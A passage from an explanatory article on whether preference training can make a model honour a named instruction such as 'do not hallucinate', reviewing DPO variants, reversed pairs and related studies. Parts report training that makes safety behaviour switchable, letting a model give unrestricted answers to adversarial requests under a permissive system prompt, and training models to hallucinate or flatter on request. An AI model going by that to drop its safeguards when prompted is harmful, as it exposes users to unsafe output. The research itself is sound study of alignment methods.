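The last row of the table uses no opposite instruction. The developer trains the model to be honest when the phrase is present and keeps its starting behaviour when the phrase is absent. One way to keep that behaviour is to penalize any departure from the reference model on prompts without the instruction. Another is to include each of those prompts twice, once with the honest answer chosen and once with the fabricated one. The combined loss for the two copies is smallest at m = 0, where the odds are the same as before training.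 Training then ends with a = 0 and b = 2.2, which gives a 0.90 chance of an honest answer with the phrase and 0.50 without it. This is recipe B, and it is probably what most people imagine when they read that a model could learn to hallucinate less on request. It requires the developer to contrast prompts with and without the instruction, as well as honest and fabricated responses.

### How far a change spreads

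In the toy model, a step on a prompt with the instruction moves the log-odds without it half as far, because a is one of the two parameters that the step changes. Real networks have no such fixed share. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an approximation for how one training step on a prompt x changes the model's log-probabilities on another prompt x′:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

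G is the direction in which the loss pushes the model's raw outputs on x. K measures how similarly the parameters influence the outputs on the two prompts, and A converts the result into changes in log-probability. The formula applies directly only to the first token of a response, but that token often determines whether the model answers or declines.

Two long prompts that differ by three words are likely to have a large K. Suppose four-fifths of a change carries over instead of half. If training with the instruction in every prompt raises the chance of an honest answer to 0.90, the chance without the instruction rises to about 0.85, and the instruction effect is only 5 points. Even more can carry over. When Gallego trained a model with only the harmless prompt, its score for following the uncensored prompt fell from 0.85 to 0.12.

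### Instructions with a changing slot

A model has to read an instruction whose content changes between prompts, even if every training prompt contains one. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, trained models to obey "don't talk about X", where X changes from one conversation to the next. Their topics included pairs of competitors, such as Nike and Adidas.

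A small change to the toy model covers this case. Let v = 1 if the instruction forbids Nike, v = −1 if it forbids Adidas, and v = 0 if there is no instruction. The model picks Adidas over Nike with probability σ(a + b · v), and half of the training prompts forbid each brand. Raising a would favour Adidas on every prompt, which would help on half of the data and hurt equally on the other half, so a stays at 0 and training changes only b. When b reaches 2.2, the model picks Adidas with probability 0.90 if Nike is forbidden and 0.10 if Adidas is forbidden. Without an instruction, the probability is still 0.50, even though every training prompt contained an instruction.

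The model needs the words in the slot to predict which response was preferred. Without using them, it cannot get its average loss below 0.69, whereas using them brings the loss down to 0.11. "Do not hallucinate" has no slot. When it is in every prompt, the honest response is always preferred, so a model can reach 0.11 without using the phrase. This is an inference from the toy model, though it fits one result from Castricato and colleagues, whose training hardly changed how often the models mentioned the topic when no instruction forbade it.

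Even in theory, the model needs to use a slot only if it cannot infer the slot's content from the rest of the prompt. If users in the training data always ask about the forbidden topic, the model can learn to dodge whatever they ask about without using the slot. Features that all the chosen responses share also don't depend on the slot. If every chosen response starts with an apology, the model may come to apologize under any prompt.

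A developer could try adding a slot to the hallucination instruction, such as "answer only if you are at least N percent sure", with N varying between prompts. For a question that the model gets right 70 percent of the time, the preferred response would be the answer when N is 50 and "I don't know" when N is 90. The preference reverses between the prompts, but the data never reward the model for inventing something it has no idea about. For faithfulness, the slot could name the source. In the earlier example of a document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the preferred response should be "Mars" if the instruction is to answer from the document, and "Paris" if it is to answer from general knowledge. This would teach the model which standard applies, which is useful but different from teaching it to avoid unsupported claims.

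### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The toy model has only two answers, so making the fabricated one less likely has to make the honest one more likely. A real model can write countless other answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the DPO loss depends only on the relative margin between the two responses and does not control where the rest of the probability goes.

As an unrealistically simple example, suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of writing "I have no information about Storyhouse" and a 10 percent chance of writing one particular invented description of the shop. Training lowers these chances to 5 percent and 0.5 percent. The odds of the honest response against the invented one have risen from 1:1 to 10:1, so the loss has fallen, but the honest response is half as likely as before. The chance of writing anything else has risen from 80 to 94.5 percent.

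Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, such as "I'm not familiar with that shop", and catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones, such as another made-up claim about Storyhouse.

One experiment produced catastrophic displacement with a single training prompt and one-word responses. The prompt asked whether the model, OLMo-1B, agreed with a statement, and training rewarded it for preferring "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely. The proposed explanation is based on the vector of numbers that a model stores for each token. Training moves the model's activations along the difference between the vectors for the chosen and rejected tokens, which makes any token whose vector points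 that way more likely. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, and what is left may have little to do with saying no.

The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that the model had written itself, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training made one refusal less likely relative to another.

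Saying "I don't know" is a kind of refusal, so a developer could easily repeat this mistake. If a model already abstains often, many pairs sampled from it will contain two abstentions, and training it to prefer the better-worded one could make it abstain less. Pairs of one abstention and one invented answer look safer. Razin and colleagues score each pair by the overlap between the model's activations for the two responses, minus the overlap of the chosen response's activations with themselves. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In the refusal data, pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score lower than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals.

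That last comparison used a version of the score adjusted for length. Without the adjustment, high scores often went to pairs whose rejected response was longer than the chosen one. Pairs that prefer a one-line "I don't know" to a paragraph of made-up claims fit this description, so it's not obvious whether they would cause trouble. A developer could check before training, since computing the score takes only one pass of the model over the data.

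Pairs that set a correct fact against a wrong one are riskier. "Obama was born in Honolulu" and "Obama was born in Chicago" differ in one word, which isolates the factual error but makes the responses very similar. The number of changed words did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments on ordinary datasets, though they cite earlier work that found displacement in controlled tests with near-identical responses. Displacement would also do more harm here than with abstention, because there are many good ways to say "I don't know" but only one correct city, so almost any probability the right answer loses goes to a wrong one.

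Reversed pairs can also interfere with each other during training. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues calculate how training on one prompt changes the probability of the chosen response to another. If the response chosen for one prompt is rejected for the other, training on each pair usually makes the other's chosen response less likely, and the effect is stronger when the model's activations for the two prompts are more similar. Two prompts that differ only in "do not hallucinate" will start out with very similar activations, so the two halves of the data will work against each other until the model represents the prompts differently. The developer wants the model to learn that difference, but the honest response may lose some probability in the process.

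Researchers disagree about the cause of displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to a squeezing effect, in which pushing down the rejected response moves probability mainly to whatever output was already most likely. For an obscure question, that may well be a fluent invention. Razin and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this account. They proved that if training cannot change the activations for the prompt, a one-token chosen response never loses probability, because the upward push on it offsets the squeezing. Changes in the activations must therefore be part of the explanation.

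The problem persists despite several proposed fixes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as a critical issue for methods like DPO, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for conditions on the loss that would prevent it. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding the term −λ · log π(y⁺ | s, x) to the loss, where λ is a positive weight, also prevented the drop in refusals, though it raised them less. This term rewards making the chosen response likely in itself, not just relative to the rejected one. But it does not help tie honesty to the phrase. If every training prompt contains "do not hallucinate", the extra push towards "I don't know" will also spread to prompts without the phrase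 and add to the unconditional shift.

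## Have models been taught to obey a named instruction in this way?

Researchers have tried several of these data designs with instructions other than "do not hallucinate". They trained models to avoid a topic, to switch a restriction on or off, to write in a given style and to respect constraints such as a word limit. Goldberg's first condition, ability, is hardly in doubt for these instructions, since a model that can write about Adidas can avoid writing about Nike. The experiments therefore mostly test the second condition, grounding.

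### A topic named in the prompt

Castricato and colleagues call their task the Pink Elephant Problem, because it is hard not to think about a pink elephant once someone has mentioned it. A system prompt bans one topic and names another to discuss instead. In their example, a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities must not mention American ones.

Other language models produced nearly all of the training data. GPT-4 proposed about 2,500 pairs of rivals or alternatives, such as Staples and Office Depot, and the researchers checked them by hand. An open model, StableBeluga2-70B, then wrote conversations that drift from the permitted topic to the banned one and end with a chatbot reply that mentions the banned topic. The same model criticized this reply and rewrote it without the banned topic. The rewritten reply became the preferred response and the original the rejected one.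 The dataset had 162,000 conversations. The researchers split it by topic pair and kept 2 percent of the pairs, or about 50, for the final test, so the models never saw those pairs in training.

They ran DPO on two OpenHermes models, which are based on Llama 2, with β set to 0.5, a fairly large value. In the test, each model wrote its own final reply to a conversation, and GPT-4 judged whether the reply mentioned the banned topic.

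| Model | Mentions without instruction | Mentions with instruction | Instruction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% | −3 points |
| OpenHermes-7B after DPO | 34% | 17% | 17 points |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% | 0 points |
| OpenHermes-13B after DPO | 34% | 15% | 19 points |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% | 8 points |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% | 20 points |

Before training, the instruction did not help the larger OpenHermes model and may have made the smaller one slightly worse. The 3-point difference has a stated error of 1.3 points, which probably understates the uncertainty because the test covers so few topic pairs. When asked directly about a banned topic, the untrained models sometimes answered, then apologized and explained that they were not allowed to discuss it.

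Training changed the results with the instruction and left those without it almost the same, which is the pattern of recipe B. It brought two small models close to GPT-4 on this task, although GPT-4 was far more capable in general. The models also kept their other abilities, since their average scores on standard benchmarks rose by less than a point. But they still mentioned the banned topic about half as often as they did without the ban. Two more passes over the data raised the smaller model's success rate on validation topics only from 80.2 to 82.8 percent.

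The unchanged column does not quite prove that the models respond to the name of the banned topic. Each training conversation started on the permitted topic, and the preferred reply went back to it. A model could therefore do well by returning to the earlier topic whenever the prompt contained an instruction of this form. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed to ban something irrelevant and check that the model still discussed the topic the user had raised. They only compared prompts with the ban to prompts without it. The test also used the same wording as the training data, and its prompts always suggested an alternative topic, whereas "do not hallucinate" suggests no alternative.

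All of these models are now obsolete, and some newer small ones obey a similar ban almost perfectly. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which the player describes a word without using certain related words. Google's gemma-3-4b-it gave an acceptable description 34.0 percent of the time without the list of forbidden words and 98.5 percent with it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 92.3 percent when it could reason before answering and 72.2 percent when it could not. These bans cover particular words, which are easier to avoid than a whole topic, and the results don't show what kind of training made the models obey.

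Bans still fail in harder cases. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the example of asking for the capital of France while forbidding the word "Paris". It tested 2,500 prompts that call for a single word, and found that when the ban failed, it had lowered the forbidden word's probability much less than when it worked, or not at all. The paper does not claim that this happens in every model. A Taboo player can choose from many good descriptions, but here the forbidden word is the natural answer. "Do not hallucinate" may often be closer to the Paris example, as when a model has already begun its sentence about the population of Tiztoutine.

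### One prompt or two opposite prompts

Castricato and colleagues had no comparison group trained on a fixed instruction, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the data design mattered. Gallego's *Configurable Safety Tuning* includes that comparison. A model answered a set of requests and then revised its answers to make them safe. Ordinary DPO trained the model to prefer the revised answers under a restrictive system prompt. The reversed version added the same pairs under a permissive system prompt, with the original answers preferred.

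Gallego then sent the models adversarial requests under each prompt, and GPT-4 classified each answer as safe or unrestricted. He reports how often the answer matched the prompt. The table converts his scores into the percentage of unrestricted answers under each prompt, so the last column shows how much the choice of prompt changed the model's behaviour.

| Model | Permissive prompt | Restrictive prompt | Difference |
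|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 85 | 27 | 58 points |
| After ordinary DPO | 12 | 4 | 8 points |
| After reversed pairs | 100 | 0 | 100 points |
| SOLAR-Instruct-10.7B | 65 | 12 | 53 points |
| After ordinary DPO | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| After reversed pairs | 96 | 0 | 96 points |

Unlike the models in the Pink Elephant study, these two already responded to the prompts before training. Ordinary DPO nearly eliminated that ability in one model and completely eliminated it in the other. It made the models safer under the restrictive prompt, as intended, but also under the permissive one. This is the clearest evidence that including a fixed instruction in every training prompt produces a shift that does not depend on the instruction. The reversed version also had twice as many training examples, but repeating the safe examples would hardly have restored the permissive behaviour.

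The pattern in these results is more reliable than the exact figures. In a second experiment, Gallego added data in which the system prompt asked for either an honest assistant or a fictional persona. When he tested the untrained models again, SOLAR matched the permissive prompt 38 percent of the time, down from 65. He does not explain the difference, so the scores may depend heavily on the choice of test requests or on chance. With the added data, reversed pairs still outperformed ordinary DPO on the permissive prompt, scoring 92 and 96 percent for the two models, compared with 12 and 0 percent.

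Gallego reports safety results only for the two prompts he trained on. These results can't confirm the toy model's prediction that training on opposite instructions leaves behavior unchanged when neither instruction is given. His general benchmarks suggest some change. For OpenHermes, three of the four scores moved by about a point or less after training with reversed pairs, but TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 52.2 to 61.7.

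### Preferences that ignore part of the prompt

In Gallego's ordinary DPO, the system prompt never changed, so the model could learn the preferences without using it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *mDPO* that varying the relevant part of the prompt from one example to the next is not enough to make a model use it. They studied models that answer questions about images. Each training example had its own image, a question and two responses, and the better response was supposed to depend on what the image showed.

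They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 such examples, then repeated the training with all the images removed. The second model scored about the same as the first, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, a benchmark of questions about images, so the images apparently contributed nothing to what DPO taught. Presumably the model could usually identify the preferred response from the text of the question and responses, for instance because it was more detailed or plausible. This fits the toy model, in which the model has to read a changing slot only if the preference changes with it.

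To make the image matter, Wang and colleagues added a second comparison, in which the response stays the same and the image changes:

−log σ(β · {log [π(y⁺ | v, x) / π₀(y⁺ | v, x)] − log [π(y⁺ | v′, x) / π₀(y⁺ | v′, x)]})

Here v is the original image and v′ is a cropped version with less of the relevant visual information. The ordinary DPO loss does not include this comparison. They also added a term that penalizes the model if the chosen response becomes less likely than it was before training.

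Hallucination here means describing something the image does not support, so it is closer to a failure of faithfulness than of factuality. On MMHalBench, Bunny's hallucination rate was 58 percent before training, 56 percent after ordinary DPO and 42 percent after mDPO. When mDPO was run without its image comparison, the rate was 53 percent, so most of the improvement depended on that comparison. LLaVA-v1.5-7B's rate was 57 percent before training, 65 percent after ordinary DPO and 54 percent after mDPO. In a separate test, Bunny mentioned 75.6 percent of the objects in the pictures before training and 67.4 percent after mDPO, so some of its gain may have come from describing less.

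Wang and colleagues warn that DPO may also train models to ignore other parts of a prompt. The system prompt could easily be one of those parts. A developer could adapt their remedy to "do not hallucinate" by using prompts with and without the phrase in place of the original and cropped images. They would need to be careful, because the model could reduce the added loss by making the honest response more likely when the phrase is present or less likely when it is absent. The latter happened with reversed pairs in the toy model.

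### Comparing instructions as well as responses

*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to written instructions. It starts with two instructions that differ in a few constraints, and a response that suits each. Training then raises the likelihood of the two matching instruction-response pairs relative to the two mismatched ones.

Let m₁ be the margin for y₁ over y₂ under x₁, and m₂ the margin for y₂ over y₁ under x₂. DPO with reversed pairs adds two separate losses:

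−log σ(β · m₁) − log σ(β · m₂)

The IOPO loss has eight terms in its published form, but they combine into something much simpler:

−log σ(β · (m₁ + m₂))

IOPO therefore uses the same comparisons as reversed pairs, but adds the two margins before computing the loss. The normalizing factors Z from the derivation of DPO cancel in this sum. mDPO omits them from its image comparison even though they do not cancel there.

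In the toy model, adding the margins first removes the unconditional shift a from the loss. Suppose the honest answer is preferred for x₁, which contains "do not hallucinate", and the fabricated answer is preferred for x₂, which lacks the phrase. Then m₁ = a + b and m₂ = −a, which sum to b, so training changes only the instruction effect. When b reaches 2.2, the chance of an honest answer is 0.90 with the phrase and still 0.50 without it. Separate losses for the reversed pairs would lower the chance without the phrase to 0.10. In this simplified setting, IOPO gives the same result as recipe B without a penalty to protect the default.

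But a loss that depends only on the sum of m₁ and m₂ can be low when one of the preferences is wrong. With β = 1, m₁ = 4 and m₂ = −1, the IOPO loss is about 0.05, even though training has moved the model in the wrong direction under x₂. Separate losses would add up to about 1.33, nearly all from the second pair, so training would keep correcting the mistake. IOPO also takes about twice as much GPU memory as ordinary DPO, because it processes four combinations at once.

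Zhang and colleagues used a language model to build about 119,000 training instructions, with an average of 4.36 constraints each on things such as content, style and format. They trained two models and tested them on new instructions from the same source, called TRACE, and on several outside benchmarks, including IFEval, whose constraints a program can check. They did not test hallucination. A response counts as correct only if it satisfies every constraint. They also tested their method without the comparison between instructions, and this version amounts to DPO on reversed pairs.

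| Training | IFEval, Qwen2-7B | IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | TRACE, Qwen2-7B | TRACE, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 74.3 | 54.5 | 52.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 52.7 | 71.5 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| Reversed pairs | 56.7 | 77.9 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| IOPO | 59.9 | 78.2 | 68.9 | 70.7 |

The figures are percentages, and those for TRACE cover instructions with more than one constraint. On IFEval, reversed pairs alone account for 4.0 points of IOPO's 7.2-point lead over ordinary DPO with Qwen, and for nearly all of its lead with Llama. On TRACE, reversed pairs alone do no better than ordinary DPO. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a difference of two points there could easily be chance. Reversing the pairs seems to help on instructions from outside the training data, but it is less certain that IOPO's extra comparison adds much.

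Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, point out that changing an instruction does not always reverse the preference. Every reply of at most 50 words also satisfies a limit of 100 words. If one instruction asks for 50 to 100 words and another for 80 to 150, a 90-word reply satisfies both. Reversed pairs suit instructions that no single response can satisfy together. Their method also includes pairs in which the preferred response satisfies both instructions and the rejected one satisfies only the instruction that was not given.

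This matters for hallucination because a correct answer is a good response with or without "do not hallucinate". Always labeling a fabrication as the preferred response when the phrase is missing wrongly treats the two prompts as opposites. A developer could instead label the correct answer as preferred under both prompts whenever the model knows it, and make the preferred response depend on the phrase only when the model does not.

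Li and colleagues had a language model write a small program to check each constraint, so they could verify that every preferred response met its constraints. After DPO on data built from IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 42.5 to 56.5 percent on 200 instructions altered with their method. It improved most on held-out IFEval instructions, which were the kind it had trained on, rising from 71.2 to 90.7 percent. On IFBench, a harder benchmark, it rose only from 26.5 to 32.0 percent. The advantage over AutoIF, an earlier way of building preference data with program-checked responses, nearly disappeared on IFBench, where AutoIF reached 31.3 percent.

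### Degrees, and instructions the model has not seen

A developer might want several levels of caution rather than just on and off. In *Configurable Preference Tuning*, Gallego tried this with writing style. He wrote four scoring guides, each for a different quality, such as how unconventional a text is. Strong models then wrote responses intended to earn a low, moderate or extremely high score, along with short system prompts for each level. One prompt for the highest level calls for fragmented, illogical text, while its low-level counterpart calls for clear, conventional prose. The dataset of reversed pairs had only 900 examples.

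Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the trained models' writing from 0 to 100, and Gallego counted a response as correct if its score fell in the range for the requested level. The share of correct responses rose from 60 to 83 percent for Mistral-Nemo-12B, and by 9 to 26 percentage points for four other models with 4 to 24 billion parameters.

Even before training, the models' scores rose and fell with the requested level, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 means a perfect ordering. For Phi-4-14B, accuracy rose from 68 to 77 percent after training, but the correlation barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.93. In that model at least, training seems mainly to have adjusted how much each prompt changes the style, since the model already linked the prompt's words to the style. Gallego used the same system prompts for training and testing, so we can't tell whether the models would respond to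 a differently worded request or to a level between the ones used in training.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, focused on instructions not seen in training. For each of about 66,000 user requests, they had GPT-4-Turbo write three system messages, each describing what a particular user values. A message might ask for a patient Python tutor who assumes basic knowledge and shows several solutions. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote a response to suit each message, which gave 197,000 examples. For preference training, the preferred response was the one written for the message in the prompt, and the rejected one was written for another message about the same request. The same capable model wrote both, so the message should often be the main clue to which is better.

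The resulting model, Janus, has 7 billion parameters. Most of its improvement came from supervised training on the responses. Another GPT-4-Turbo judge scored it 4.17 out of 5 on 921 prompts with new system messages, compared with 3.93 for an instruction-tuned version of the same base model. For a version trained on a third of the supervised data, adding DPO raised the score from 4.14 to 4.24. Janus is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to follow a wide range of new system messages, but weaker evidence for using preference pairs to teach this.

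Lee and colleagues also separated the effect of the system messages from that of better responses. The model scored 3.88 when trained on generally helpful responses without system messages. Training on the tailored responses alone raised the score to 4.01, and adding the messages raised it to 4.17. More than 40 percent of the gain therefore came from training on the tailored responses without the instructions that explained them.

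Removing the system messages at test time reduced Janus's score only slightly. Lee and colleagues treat this as a sign of robustness, and it is one for a product. But it is disappointing as a measure of obedience, because a response can score well for general quality even if it ignores the message. Janus's responses to the same request under three different messages shared less wording than those of GPT-4-Turbo or the instruction-tuned model. This is a better sign because it suggests that the message affected the output, though it doesn't prove that each response followed its message.

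The new messages also came from a process similar to the one that produced the training messages, although people checked the new ones. Testing on new messages is harder than repeating the training prompts, as Gallego did, or changing only the topic in the same sentence, as Castricato and colleagues did. The equivalent for "do not hallucinate" would be to train with several phrasings and test with others, such as "leave out anything you are not sure of".

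### Small models and automatic judges

These researchers trained only small models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Newer work on conflicting preferences often stays in this range. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), for example, uses models with 3 to 8 billion. Within the range, size has no clear effect. In Gallego's style experiment, the 24-billion-parameter model gained 26 points, the 14-billion model gained 9, and the 4-billion model gained 14. A larger model may need less of this training, since GPT-4 had the biggest instruction effect in the Pink Elephant study without being trained this way.

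Much of the evidence also depends on language models as judges. This is a minor worry for banned topics. Two of the researchers graded 200 replies without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed with GPT-4 on 98.5 and 94.5 percent of the replies and with each other on 95.5 percent. In the Janus study, human judges rated the model's responses as good as or better than those of an older GPT-4 in 66.4 percent of comparisons. A score of 93 for absurd prose is harder to interpret.

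Hallucination is harder to judge than any of these properties. GPT-4 can check whether a chatbot has mentioned Nike from the reply alone, but to check whether a description of Storyhouse is made up, it would need information about which bookstores exist in Hong Kong.

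## Has this been tried with hallucination itself?

Developers often use preference training to reduce hallucination with no instruction in the prompt, but that can only show a change that occurs regardless of instructions. Experiments with prompts that call for more or less hallucination are rarer. Among these, *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* comes closest to Goldberg's proposal. It trained one model to follow opposite descriptions of how it should behave. One description begins "You hallucinate a lot". The other begins "You are very accurate" and includes an instruction to assume that something is true only if the model has evidence.

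### Training on opposite descriptions

The method, Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT), uses each question twice, once with each description, and trains the model to give the answer that fits. The loss is

L = −λ₁ · log π(y₁ | x, p₁) − λ₂ · log π(y₂ | x, p₂)

where x is the question, p₁ and p₂ are the two descriptions, y₁ and y₂ are the answers that fit them, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The data look like reversed pairs, but the loss contains no rejected response, so this is supervised training and not DPO.

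On multiple-choice questions, the supervised loss and the DPO loss are almost the same. If a question has two options and the model puts all its probability on them, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. The supervised loss, −log π(y₁), then equals −log σ(log [π(y₁)/π(y₂)]), which is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference model. When the model writes freely, the supervised loss raises the probability of the fitting answer but doesn't specifically lower that of the unwanted one.

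The test used three behaviours from the Behavioral Question Datasets: hallucination, preferring immediate rewards, and sycophancy. The paper pools their scores and gives no separate figure for hallucination. An answer counts as correct if its label matches the description in the prompt. Because every option carries one of two labels, we can also work out from the scores how often a model picked the undesirable option under each description, assuming it always picked one. With the descriptions alone, Llama-3.1-8B picked it 85 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the undesirable behaviour and 42 percent when it asked for the opposite. After PFT, the figures were 99 and 5 percent.

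| Training | Difference, Qwen2.5-3B | Difference, Qwen2.5-7B | Difference, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, descriptions in the prompt | 20 points | 27 points | 43 points |
| DPO, undesirable side only | 11 points | 26 points | 39 points |
| DPO, desirable side only | −7 points | 27 points | 29 points |
| DPO, both sides | 26 points | 42 points | 88 points |
| Ordinary supervised training, both sides | 4 points | 36 points | 93 points |
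| PFT | 39 points | 55 points | 93 points |

One-sided DPO never increased the difference. In the paper, Llama trained only on the desirable side picked the undesirable option less often when the prompt discouraged it (27 percent instead of 42), but also when the prompt asked for it (57 percent instead of 85). Gallego's models also lost their response to the permissive prompt. DPO on both sides increased the difference in all three models, as Goldberg would predict.

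The case for PFT over simpler methods is weaker. PFT updates the model on both descriptions at once, but on Llama it did no better than ordinary supervised training on both. The scores for all the methods in the table are multiples of two-thirds of a percent, which suggests the test had only 150 questions, or about 50 on hallucination if the three behaviours had equal shares. With so few questions, gaps of several points between methods could easily be chance.

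A bigger problem is that picking an option labelled as hallucination differs from fabricating. The model only has to recognize which of the given texts suits a character who hallucinates a lot, and it could do that without any signal about which facts it has learned.

The paper also tested the models without answer options, and a version of GPT-4o scored how well each answer fitted the description, out of 10. PFT raised Llama's score from 7.77 to 8.69 when the prompt asked for undesirable behaviour, but only from 8.23 to 8.29 when it asked for the opposite. The larger Qwen model's scores rose from 4.63 to 6.00 and from 7.61 to 7.97, respectively. So in free text, training mainly made the models better at misbehaving on request. For hallucination, GPT-4o was instructed to rate how much of the answer was made up, but the instructions included no source to check it against.

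The only result for the hallucination pair alone concerns side effects. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.0 to 65.8 percent after training on that pair, while the Qwen models' accuracy stayed level or rose slightly.

### A marker for unsupported content

*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) trained a model with a marker that controls how much it hallucinates. The paper used WikiBio, a dataset for training models to write biographies from tables of facts. Many of its biographies contain phrases that the table does not support, and a model trained on them learns to add such phrases too. Filippova marked each training example with its degree of unsupported content so that the model could learn what the marker meant. A user could then request a faithful text by supplying the marker for a low degree. Human raters confirmed that the texts became more faithful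 without covering less of the table.

This is grounding in Goldberg's sense, at least for faithfulness. The marker meant nothing to the model before training, and it came to control how much the model made up. The model could learn to use the marker because it varied between examples and predicted something about the text. But the training used no preference pairs, and it attached the markers to different biographies rather than to two versions of the same one. If short biographies tended to contain less unsupported material, the model would have learned to treat the low marker partly as an instruction to write less.

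*Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) combined a similar marker with contrastive learning, which trains a model to favour good examples over bad ones. The marker was needed because the good examples were reference texts that contained hallucinations, so contrastive learning alone left some in the output. Preference pairs have the same weakness, because if the developer misses an unsupported claim in the preferred response, training makes that claim more likely.

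### A system message that no one can read

In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2024) trained the instruction instead of the model. Their method, SynTra, starts with a task in which software can detect every hallucination. The model receives a list of random names and must return those that start with a certain letter. Any name not on the list is a hallucination. Orca and Vicuna, two models with 13 billion parameters each, kept to the list less than 17 percent of the time.

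A language model converts each token into a vector. Jones and colleagues added extra vectors, which need not correspond to any words, after an ordinary system message and adjusted them until the model did better on the names task. To keep the vectors from capturing quirks of that task, they also penalized changes to the model's output on 50,000 unrelated prompts. They then used the same vectors when the model answered questions from retrieved documents, summarized meetings and wrote clinical reports. GPT-4 judged whether each response contained anything the source did not support.

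| What was trained | Hallucination rate, Orca | Hallucination rate, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| System message, names task only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message, names task and unrelated prompts | 18.3% | 33.4% |
| Whole model, names task only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| Whole model, names task and unrelated prompts | 31.5% | 33.7% |

The rates are averages over the three tasks. Training only the system message leaves the model's own parameters unchanged, so removing the added vectors restores the original model exactly. The 7.5-point reduction for Orca is therefore entirely an instruction effect. Most of the reduction came from clinical reports, where the rate fell from 47.0 to 28.6 percent. It fell by about 2 points on each of the other two tasks.

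For Goldberg's argument, this is good evidence of ability, because it shows that something in the system prompt can make a model more faithful on tasks that its training did not include. But it is not evidence that the English words "do not hallucinate" can do the same, because the optimization could choose inputs that no sentence could produce. Training the whole model on the names task made Orca worse at the real tasks, so a developer who builds pairs from an artificial task to teach a model what the phrase means may not get the same benefit.

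### Pairs that swap the supplied facts

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) used preference pairs to teach faithfulness. In its task, a model receives a request and a list of short claims, and must write a text that contains no other claims. The model has to use every claim on the list in the full version of the task, but can leave some out in the partial version. Software based on language models splits the text into claims and checks them against the list.

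To build a pair, they start with a request, a list of claims and a response that contains those claims. They drop some claims at random and have a model write a new response from the shorter list. When the prompt includes the full list, the original response is preferred because the new one omits claims. When it includes the shorter list, the preference reverses because the original now contains claims the prompt doesn't support.

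This resembles "don't talk about X", with the list of claims as the changing slot. But He and colleagues used only one of the two versions of each pair. They favoured the original response when another model, given the request but not the claims, assigned it a sufficiently higher probability than the new one. They did this instead of choosing at random because a response written from very few claims may not answer the request well. Their rule protects usefulness, but it also lets a model partly predict the preferred response without using the claims. In the partial version of the task, both responses are acceptable under the full list, so a preference for the original teaches the model to include more rather than to invent less.

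They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supervised training on this kind of task, then ran a version of DPO that adjusts for length.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Full tasks, F1 | Full tasks, flawless responses | Partial tasks, supported claims | Partial tasks, flawless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.1 | 3.7% | 73.6% | 36.7% |
| After supervised training | 81.9 | 11.7% | 87.6% | 57.8% |
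| After preference training as well | 91.0 | 28.0% | 93.3% | 52.9% |

F1 is again a score out of 100, and here it falls if the response adds or omits claims. Supervised training provided more than half of the improvement on both kinds of task. Preference training helped further on the full tasks. On the partial tasks, it raised the average share of supported claims but reduced the share of responses with no unsupported claims. The final model slightly outscored GPT-4o on both averages, but 72 percent of its responses to the full tasks still added or omitted something.

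The hardest task asked the model to write a famous person's biography using claims from another famous person's life. One prompt asked for a biography of Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics, with claims taken from Erwin Schrödinger's life. Llama's F1 on such prompts rose from 23.7 to 81.0 after training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0 because it consistently refused to write false statements. A developer who wants "do not hallucinate" to mean both "stick to the source" and "say only what is true" would have to decide whether the model should follow a false source or refuse.

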